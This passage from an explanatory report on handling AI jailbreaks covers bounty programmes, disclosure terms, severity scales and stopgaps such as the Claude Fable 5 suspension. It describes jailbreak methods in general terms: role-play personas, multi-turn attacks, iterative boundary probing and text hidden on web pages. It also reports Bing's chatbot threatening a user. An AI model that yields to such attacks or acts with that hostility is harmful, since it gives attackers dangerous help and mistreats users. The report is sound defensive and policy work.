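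Retraining also did little against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tried two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from their data. Among the attacks that got a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts. A separate system called active monitoring caught 51% and 79%. When a reply looks harmful, this system separates the user's harmful question from the text around it and puts ten other harmful questions into that text. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the text is probably a universal jailbreak, whatever its wording.

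Active monitoring flagged 1% of harmless prompts, too many for automatic blocking on a large service. It also works from a harmful reply, so it can spot a new jailbreak only after the chatbot has written such a reply. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to point human analysts to attacks that the ordinary detector misses, so that the analysts can add them to the training data.

The slow change the researchers found may not hold for role-play in general. They left out more than 1,000 prompts, many of them long stories meant to draw out explicit content, because these couldn't be combined with other requests. They also left out attacks spread over several messages and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. Votes on a website are also only a rough guide to what people send to a chatbot. The 5.5% figure is therefore good evidence that a detector gets worse if it isn't updated,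 but a poor estimate of how fast that would happen today.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

A bounty programme pays outsiders who find weaknesses. The developer can learn of a dangerous jailbreak before anyone uses it to do harm, and the finder explains the whole method, which the developer would otherwise have to reconstruct from its logs.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Accepted applicants can submit reports at any time and get free access to a copy of the company's latest model with the live classifiers. Anthropic has also run bounties on unreleased classifiers to find weaknesses before launch.

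OpenAI used to run separate bounties for individual products. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) only GPT-5. Both required a single prompt that would get answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, reduced the number of questions to five and offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

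These programmes target the jailbreaks that could do the most damage and miss most others. A role-play prompt that only unblocks instructions for making one illegal drug is not universal, and the biology questions are not about drugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 challenge also required a single prompt that worked in a new conversation without triggering moderation. That appears to exclude stories that become harmful over many messages, like "Time Bandit".

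OpenAI (2026) also has a broader public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which it launched in March. The programme accepts, for example, attacks in which text on a web page takes control of a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may decide case by case to reward reports of flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. Someone with a serious jailbreak therefore can't know in advance whether the programme will accept it.

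### Open forms, outside testers and public posts

A public reporting form can bring in jailbreaks from people who would never apply to a bounty programme, including those who find one by accident. Anthropic opened such a form for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, limited to jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The company doesn't pay for these reports, which may discourage people from spending weeks looking for a jailbreak.

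Outside testers, such as government institutes and specialist organisations, can search for jailbreaks systematically, often before a model is released. FAR.AI, a non-profit run by Adam Gleave, tests models for several leading developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that even with Gleave's contacts, developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for updates and don't guarantee that they will act.

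A finding may also reach the developer late or without the details it needs. Anthropic learned from a US government letter that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a statement quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company complained that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the report and its evidence with the government and Amazon. According to Quartz (2026), the company has since promised selected government partners more early access to future models, which could help it learn of some jailbreaks before release.

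CERT/CC is most useful when one flaw affects several companies, because it can tell all of them and agree with them on a publication date, as it has done for software flaws since 1988. OpenAI learned of the "Time Bandit" jailbreak through CERT/CC. But CERT/CC can only pass on what somebody reports, and it relies on developers to respond.

Developers can also search public posts for jailbreaks. This takes little effort and turns up prompts that many people may already be using, but by then attackers can read them too. Some jailbreaks become public late or never, as with the prompts that Discord users kept among themselves in 2023. 0DIN, an independent bounty programme for generative AI, says it already had eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 when one made headlines. 0DIN benefits from making such collections sound important, but most working jailbreaks plausibly never make the news.

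### The terms at five developers

Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak and had trouble reporting it, so he and Gleave are not neutral. But their comparison of reporting terms is specific, and the rules published by Anthropic and OpenAI largely confirm it. The table combines their comparison with those rules. An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract that forbids the signer to reveal certain information.

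| Developer and subject | What an outsider can report | Secrecy and publication | Who grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks, after acceptance to the bounty | NDA; no publication without consent, even after a repair | Anthropic, by an internal rubric |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5; open to anyone | No NDA; publication after agreeing on the timing | Anthropic |
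| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, after acceptance to the bounty | NDA on prompts, answers, findings and messages | OpenAI, by a rubric reporters can't see |
| Google | Individual replies, through buttons and forms in the product | No process for agreeing on publication | No grade reaches the reporter |
| Meta | No jailbreak programme | No process | Nobody |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Model problems, by email | No process | No grade reaches the reporter |

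People who report a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic may also tell other developers whose models have the same weakness, but it is unclear whether the biology programme's NDA allows this. The difference is surprising because a biological weapon could do at least as much damage as a cyberattack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. The timing is consistent with this, but another possible reason for more secrecy in biology is that software companies can patch the flaws a cyber jailbreak reveals, while there is no comparable way to protect people from a pathogen whose recipe has been published.

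That would justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but not a ban on ever mentioning that a jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that keep the harmful details secret permanently but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed waiting period ends. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

Some of the essay's other requests were already partly met when it came out on 3 August 2026. For example, it calls for bounties that run all year instead of for a month or two. Anthropic's biology programme was ongoing by then, and OpenAI had made its own permanent in July. The request for year-round programmes that cover many kinds of harm has not been met.

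Developers also have a conflict of interest when they grade jailbreaks. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published rubrics and appeals to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics. Anthropic and several partners have begun work on a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

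At SpaceXAI, the difficulty is getting an answer. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address named in its bounty rules. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he had no way to know whether anyone had read the report or acted on it.

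Google gives people who report jailbreaks even less acknowledgment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its "thumbs-down" button, which lets a user mark a reply as unsafe but sends no confirmation. They also tried a form for reporting illegal content, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Both are for complaints about a particular reply and have no place to explain the method that produced it. A developer that receives only the reply may block that answer and leave the jailbreak working for other requests.

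Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", unlike fixing an ordinary software bug. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a filter may quickly stop a class of attacks while the model behind it stays vulnerable for much longer. But slow repair is a better reason to avoid promising quick fixes than to refuse reports. Long-term work needs examples too, and an outside researcher may have one that Google's staff have not found.

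Companies can differ in these ways and still get the same broad safety grade. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index, with Meta at D+ and SpaceXAI at D-. That category covers much more than reporting, so the shared C+ is little help in judging whether an outsider who found a dangerous jailbreak could get it to the right team.

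### Silence, embargo or publication

Someone who finds a jailbreak can keep quiet, tell the developer privately and wait for a repair before publishing, or publish immediately. Keeping quiet doesn't help attackers, but it leaves the weakness for someone else to find. Publishing immediately warns users and pressures the developer, but it also gives attackers a working method.

People in software security settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, which gives a company time to fix a flaw without letting it suppress the finding. The researcher reports the flaw privately and agrees to an embargo, usually a few months long, while the company repairs it. The researcher can warn other affected companies during the embargo and publish when it ends.

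The biology bounties take reports privately but don't guarantee that the secrecy will end. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own faults, especially when payment isn't guaranteed. On the forum Hacker News, users complained that people who joined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. One user who was interested in this kind of work said the NDA was a lot to ask, but these comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away.

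Reporting a jailbreak outside a bounty programme is risky because testing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Companies' promises of legal protection for security researchers may not apply, since many of their programmes exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Other researchers may publish one out of frustration or to force a quick repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to a security researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products, and they blame companies that make legal threats or break promises made in good faith.

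The jailbreaker known as "Pliny the Liberator" is known for publishing his methods, but on 24 July 2026 he said he was withholding a universal jailbreak. Withholding it denies attackers a ready-made prompt, but outsiders have only his word that it works, and a developer can't study it unless he shares it privately. He has reason to doubt that publication leads to lasting fixes. In an earlier interview with VentureBeat, he said that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, and that a few retries or small changes of wording usually got a supposedly patched prompt working again. That is his own account, but it matches what Shen and colleagues found when they misspelled a few words in old prompts.

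### Legal duties and liability

The main laws on reporting AI incidents barely address jailbreaks themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also defines incidents mainly by actual harm and loss of control. A researcher who shows that a jailbreak works would therefore not normally trigger either duty, and neither law sets a fixed deadline for repairing a jailbreak.

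Liability law may discourage developers from acknowledging reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could later help injured people prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as one reason companies don't respond. They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, as evidence that liability worries developers. OpenAI stopped supporting the bill after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it, since an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

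### A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

As a longer-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, so that a researcher would report a jailbreak once instead of negotiating with each company. The organisation would check who the researcher is, take reports all year and grade them on one scale, with outside specialists checking the chatbot's most dangerous answers. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for developers to fix the flaw.

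Once the embargo ended, the researcher could publish with credit and receive a developer-funded reward. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took, which outsiders currently can't see. It could also securely store examples for developers to train their classifiers on. Some sharing already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the public doesn't know how much.

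Under the plan, an NDA with one company would no longer keep others from learning of a jailbreak that also works on their models. The plan would also create a single store of working jailbreaks that would tempt thieves. If developers funded the clearinghouse, its grades would need protection from their influence.

A small part of this system already exists. In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC, which can then coordinate the response. This lets a researcher without contacts at an AI company report a flaw to an organisation that knows how to handle an embargo. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

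## Checking a report and grading its severity

A jailbreak report may be little more than a screenshot and a claim. Before deciding how to respond, the developer has to find out whether the technique works and what someone could do with it. Both questions came up soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, when Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model within 48 hours. He posted replies about cyberattacks and chemistry, and a text he said was the model's system prompt.

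VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* relays Anthropic's response to the trade publication SecurityWeek. The company said that some of the replies did not come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information that was already public. It also said it had no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

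### Five checks

The developer first needs to check whether someone else can reproduce the attack. This requires the full conversation, the settings and the name of the product, because the final reply shows little of how the attacker obtained it. Pliny reportedly used several agents at once, very long inputs, substituted characters, a narrative frame and requests split into small pieces. A tester who copied only one of these techniques could easily fail and wrongly conclude that the attack doesn't work.

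A few failed attempts to reproduce a jailbreak are weak evidence that the report is wrong, even if the tester uses the exact prompt. A jailbreak that works one time in ten will fail in all of ten independent attempts about 35% of the time, and in all of thirty about 4% of the time. CNAS also recommends reproducing variants of the attack.

The developer also has to confirm which model wrote the reply. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an application can send the request to another model, and Anthropic tells programmers to handle such refusals as normal responses instead of errors. A user may get an answer from a weaker model without noticing. An attack that uses several agents makes it even harder to tell where a reply came from. Anthropic can compare a posted reply with its own records, but outsiders can't, so they have to rely on its statement that some of Pliny's examples came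 from elsewhere.

It also helps to know which safeguard failed, since the classifiers may still work after a story gets the model to stop refusing. The system prompt that Pliny posted is irrelevant here, whether or not it is genuine. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't consider it a cybersecurity risk when users extract them.

Next, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the reply is correct, since a chatbot can write confident-sounding instructions that would never work. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* makes accuracy part of the definition of a universal jailbreak.

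Whether a correct reply is dangerous depends on what the safeguards are supposed to prevent. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), are also part of a security professional's job, but Fable 5 should block them for now.
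- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, mostly help defenders. The classifiers still block many of them as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, should get through.

A technique that only unblocks scans of public systems has bypassed little more than the safety margin. The most serious reply that Pliny posted allegedly explained how to exploit low-level software flaws. That reply would belong in the high-risk category if it was correct and detailed enough to use.

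One alarming reply doesn't show whether a technique works on other requests, so the tester keeps the frame and changes the request, first within the same subject and then in others. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

The tester should also try longer tasks. CNAS reports, citing Fable 5's model card, that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours, but took days to extend it to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. So at least one team broke Fable 5 quickly, whether or not Pliny did. But a few posted replies can't show whether his technique would also have worked on a long task.

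The last step is to check what the attacker could have got elsewhere by searching the web, running ordinary security tools or asking a weaker model. Anthropic relied on this comparison when it called some of Pliny's examples public information. It made a similar argument about the Amazon report that led to US export controls on Fable 5, saying other leading models could already do the same thing. The comparison is convincing only if it is specific, because an encyclopedia article about a type of software flaw doesn't provide working instructions for exploiting that flaw in a particular program.

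Anthropic also told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. A few weeks later, when writing about severity, Anthropic used a wider definition that included jailbreaks that unblock only minor misbehaviour. By that definition, Pliny may well have jailbroken Fable 5, and the disagreement is mostly about how much it mattered. The public record shows no confirmed universal jailbreak, as VPNCentral concluded, but it also doesn't show that Anthropic was right about every reply.

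### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if only some of the answers work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which ones. Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that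 works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth.

The other two axes measure how quickly the jailbreak could become a real problem. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0. A jailbreak's severity can therefore rise as soon as someone publishes it.

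Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about expertise in using chatbots. A professional hacker might learn nothing new from the chatbot's answers to a role-play prompt that any beginner can paste into a chat. Another role-play attack might need an experienced jailbreaker to steer the story through fifty messages, but the chatbot might then reveal flaws that the professional would have missed.

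If $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ are the scores for gain, breadth, weaponization and discoverability, the initial level is

$$L = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ f(G + B + W + D) & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $f$ converts the total into a level. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, and the grader doesn't go on to the other axes. In all other cases the initial level is a floor, which graders may raise but not lower.

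The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise a severity grade. A single output may be dangerous enough by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The jailbreak may create a much greater risk when combined with other unrepaired findings. Or there may be no way to limit the problem soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model. This last reason could apply to many role-play attacks, since developers want the model to remain able to play a character.

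Adding the scores can give a small gain from a technique that is broad, easy and public the same total as a large gain from one that few people could find or use, although the two pose quite different problems for a developer. Only a gain of exactly zero overrides the other axes, so the result depends heavily on whether the grader counts a slight gain as zero.

### What the CNAS proposal adds and leaves out

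CNAS had proposed four axes on 26 June for US government officials deciding how strongly to react to a jailbreak. These axes partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cyber | Universality, within one field or across several |
| Does it last through a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |
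| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |

The CJS scale has a significant omission in that it doesn't measure depth, or how far into a long task a jailbreak keeps working. A cyberattack can take many steps, and a persona that gets one harmful reply may stop working halfway through. Anthropic's draft touches on this only under breadth, where it says a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps of a harmful task. But a technique could work on many separate questions and still fail in a long conversation. "Time Bandit" was the reverse case, because it needed several messages to work at all.

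The CJS scale also covers only cyberattacks, so it has no grade for a story that gets a chatbot to give instructions for a chemical weapon, even though that could be among the most serious jailbreaks a developer sees. CNAS's axes apply to any subject. They also distinguish between publishing a technique and publishing a ready-made prompt, which matters for role-play because anyone can copy a persona prompt without understanding why it works.

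CNAS doesn't say how to combine its four axes, so two officials could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether the jailbreak is an emergency. Anthropic's draft gives them a total and a minimum level. It also covers how many of the outputs work and whether a remedy is near, which the CNAS axes don't.

Neither scale accounts for what the model can access. As Kumari reports in *Explained*, Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A persona prompt that produces only offensive text in a simple chatbot could be much more harmful in an agent that can open customer records. The developer can grade the technique, but each business that uses the model has to work out what a jailbroken agent could do with the business's data.

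### Two worked examples

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. The company imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw that month and assumes no other tool or model could do so then, so the capability gain is large. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, but graders could still raise the final level because the draft lists a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

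Anthropic then imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell today. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak and its severity drops to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

This result is reasonable for the output but could mislead about the technique. A current model may recognise Log4Shell because its training data described it, so the test can't show whether the jailbreak would help find an undiscovered flaw. A careful grader would try the technique on unpublished flaws, or on software written for the test, before grading it zero.

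A hypothetical role-play jailbreak might use a persona prompt that has been on a public website for months. The prompt gets a chatbot to explain in general terms how famous computer viruses spread, at about the level of an encyclopedia article. It works on many such questions, and any beginner can paste it in. Breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability would all be high, but the grader doesn't score them because the capability gain is zero, which makes the jailbreak CJS-0. On the CNAS axes, the same prompt would rate high for universality within its field and for diffusion, and low for unlocks. Its depth would depend on whether it kept working in longer conversations.

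A grade of zero is reasonable for this chatbot today, but it could change quickly. If the developer releases a more capable model, the same prompt might get it to write exploits that few experts could. The grade would then jump, because the prompt is already broad, easy to use and public. The developer should therefore keep such prompts and retest them on each new model. It should also test them in combination with other findings, since a persona that only stops the model from refusing could become dangerous alongside a separate trick that gets past the classifiers.

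### Who decides that the gain is zero?

Anthropic's draft doesn't remove the conflict of interest that developers have when they grade jailbreaks of their own models. The rule against lowering the initial level offers some protection, since a company that calculates a high score can't then argue for a lower level. But it can still choose low scores for the four axes. The zero rule makes capability gain especially important, and Anthropic defended itself on that point in June.

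Bringing in other companies helps only partly. Quartz reports that Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They may catch one another's mistakes, but several also build AI models and would benefit from lenient rules. CNAS would give the assessment to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. Officials don't have the same commercial interest, although they might overreact to a frightening demonstration.

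A company could make its grades easier to check by naming the tool, public source or rival model it used for comparison. An outside expert could then try the same task with that alternative. If the alternative failed, the expert would have good grounds to dispute a score of zero, even without access to the company's logs.

### When a weaker rival lowers the grade

Capability gain also depends on what other companies' models will do. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, it found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those models above $14,200.

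These tests took place weeks after Pliny's claim and used known techniques, so they don't settle whether he had found something new. But they show why the choice of comparison matters. If someone jailbreaks Fable 5 for help they could have got by spending $58 on a Grok 4.5 jailbreak, the gain from breaking Fable 5 is arguably zero. In explaining the axis, Anthropic counts "publicly deployed resources" among the attacker's existing tools, but doesn't specify whether these include a rival model that the attacker has to jailbreak first.

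The low grade makes some sense. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest leading models people can access. Attackers refused by one chatbot can try another, so fixing Fable 5 alone would barely hinder them.

The reasoning becomes circular, however, when several models share a weakness. Suppose the same story gets dangerous help from two companies' models, and that help is available nowhere else. Each jailbreak gives the attacker nothing new compared with the other model. Both companies could therefore record CJS-0 and leave the weakness alone, although the attacker would lose the capability if both repaired it. This could easily happen, because literary framings often work on many companies' models.

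0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats a shared weakness in the opposite way. Its formula gives a higher score to a technique that works on several companies' models:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30F)$$

Here $V$ is the share of tested companies affected, $M$ the share of models, $S$ the share of subjects to which the technique transfers, and $F$ the average fidelity of the outputs. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, transfers to two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%, which gives it a score of 6.95 out of 10. With the same figures, the hypothetical persona prompt would also score 6.95, even though it is CJS-0, because none of the four terms measures whether the attacker could find the text elsewhere. The formula is therefore a better measure of how widespread a weakness is than of how much harm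 it could do.

A possible compromise is to compare what a jailbreak provides with public information, ordinary tools and what other chatbots provide without a jailbreak. Both companies in the example would then have to record a gain. A weak rival also lowers the grade only for tasks it can do. FAR.AI measured how easily safeguards fail, not how skilled the models are at hacking, so its results don't show that Grok could replace Fable 5 for the hardest attacks.

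### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware noted the similarity in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write the framework. Like the draft, it covers only cyber jailbreaks. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on nearly the same four axes, then adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical.

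The Forum groups the axes into severity (how serious the technique is) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use). This makes it easier to tell a dangerous but obscure jailbreak from a mild, widely available one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in software security, which already has separate systems for such questions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a software flaw is, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use it.

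Capability gain also has more influence in the Forum's version. Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should make it harder for a trivial jailbreak to get a high rating just because it is popular. The top score for gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model without safeguards. A technique gets the top score for scope if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign.

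The Forum also says that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless. Developers should handle it under their usual policies and security ratings. This approach fits the hypothetical persona prompt, which may still break the chatbot's rules even though it gives an attacker nothing new.

Rivals with weak safeguards remain a problem because the comparison still depends on which tools are available. Tom's Hardware counts chatbots with fewer safeguards among the alternatives when it explains why help with a common attack might score zero. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

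## The first response, with the Claude Fable 5 suspension as an example

A developer that has confirmed a jailbreak, or can't rule one out, needs a stopgap until a better filter or a retrained model is ready. The stopgap limits the harm within hours or days but doesn't fix the cause. The less the developer knows about the attack, the more harmless use it has to interrupt to be sure of stopping it.

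### Seven stopgaps and who pays for them

The table lists the measures roughly from narrowest to broadest. The speeds are estimates for a developer that hosts the model itself and has the necessary tools ready.

| Stopgap | Speed | Reach | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the known text | Minutes to hours | Copies and close variants of one prompt | Almost nobody, except people who quote the prompt |
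| Suspend accounts | Minutes, once staff find them | The users it catches, whatever their technique | Users whom the developer suspends by mistake |
| Lower a classifier's threshold | Hours | Attacks the classifier already finds somewhat suspicious | People with harmless requests on nearby subjects |
| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | Hours, if the routing exists | Whatever the classifier flags | The same people, who get a poorer answer instead of none |
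| Limit conversation length | Hours | Attacks that need many messages | Writers, players and anyone with a long task |
| Restrict access to verified customers | Hours if the checks exist, otherwise weeks | Everyone who has not passed a check | Newcomers and small organisations |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | All use of the hosted model | Everyone |

Blocking known text is nearly always worth doing because it takes so little work, but it is easy to get around, as Shen and colleagues showed with misspelled prompts. Blocking a copied persona prompt stops people who found it online but hardly slows the person who wrote it.

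Suspending accounts is useful against attacks that need many tries. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the safeguards all block, distorts the text at random until some get through, and then tries to increase the share that gets through. This produces many blocked prompts, so a developer that watches its accounts has a chance to intervene before the attack is finished. Suspending accounts does little against a role-play prompt that thousands of people each paste in once.

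A lower classifier threshold also covers variants that nobody has reported yet. Few people would notice if a chatbot blocked more questions about nerve agents, but a great many would notice if it did the same for ordinary code. For a role-play jailbreak, the developer can lower the threshold for the dangerous subject without restricting fiction in general.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes each false positive less disruptive, so the developer can tolerate more of them. Anthropic has handled flagged requests about hacking and biology this way since Fable 5's release, and in its early data more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. But the method only helps if the weaker model can't do the same harm. It would do little against a story that draws out a drug recipe, because an older model may be just as able to supply the recipe.

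The developer also has to decide whether to tell the user about the switch. At first, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models without telling the affected users. It estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but it soon apologised and made the safeguard visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. A notice lets honest users rephrase the request or use another tool, but it also shows attackers which attempts failed, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking depends on that feedback.

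Restricting access keeps the model available to people the developer trusts, provided the developer has already checked who they are. Withdrawing the model makes sense when a jailbreak gives many people a dangerous capability and nothing narrower will block it. Withdrawal achieves most when no other chatbot provides the same capability.

CNAS recommends that the US government match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. The responses range from a patch, through wider corrections to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. It adds that if a jailbreak unlocks help with cyberattacks, officials can also help strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect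 on power grids or banks. It has not promised this for less severe jailbreaks, which will be far more common.

### Bing's conversation limits in 2023

Early in 2023, Microsoft tried limiting the length of conversations in Bing's chat mode, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. After a preview opened on 7 February, the chatbot sometimes became hostile or sentimental in long conversations, using the name Sydney, an internal code name that the model had picked up. It threatened a user who had posted its hidden instructions online, and it declared its love to the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose during a two-hour exchange. Much of this involved no jailbreak, but, as with a jailbreak, Microsoft needed to limit the behaviour before it could change the model.

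Microsoft said long sessions could confuse the model. On 17 February it capped conversations at five turns and daily use at 50, counting a user's message and Bing's reply as one turn. It also made the application end the chat if someone asked about Bing's feelings. Four days later it raised the cap to six turns per conversation, and it kept easing the limits until they reached 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day.

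The cap applied to every user at once, and many were furious. Some called the chatbot useless. The cap interrupted the slow drift of long conversations, but it couldn't stop attacks that fit into one message. Some users still brought Sydney back with special prompts, or with text hidden on a web page that the chatbot read. A year later, prompts that made the renamed chatbot threaten people were in the news again. Microsoft didn't remove the setting through which people could still reach the underlying model until August 2024, so the cause remained for about 18 months after the stopgap.

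A five-turn cap would have hindered the gradual "Time Bandit" attack but not Icaro Lab's single-message poems. It would also have ended most interactive fiction.

### More than 18 days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in hacking, and Mythos 5 has fewer.

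According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening about its researchers' report of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.

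Both models were still available at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

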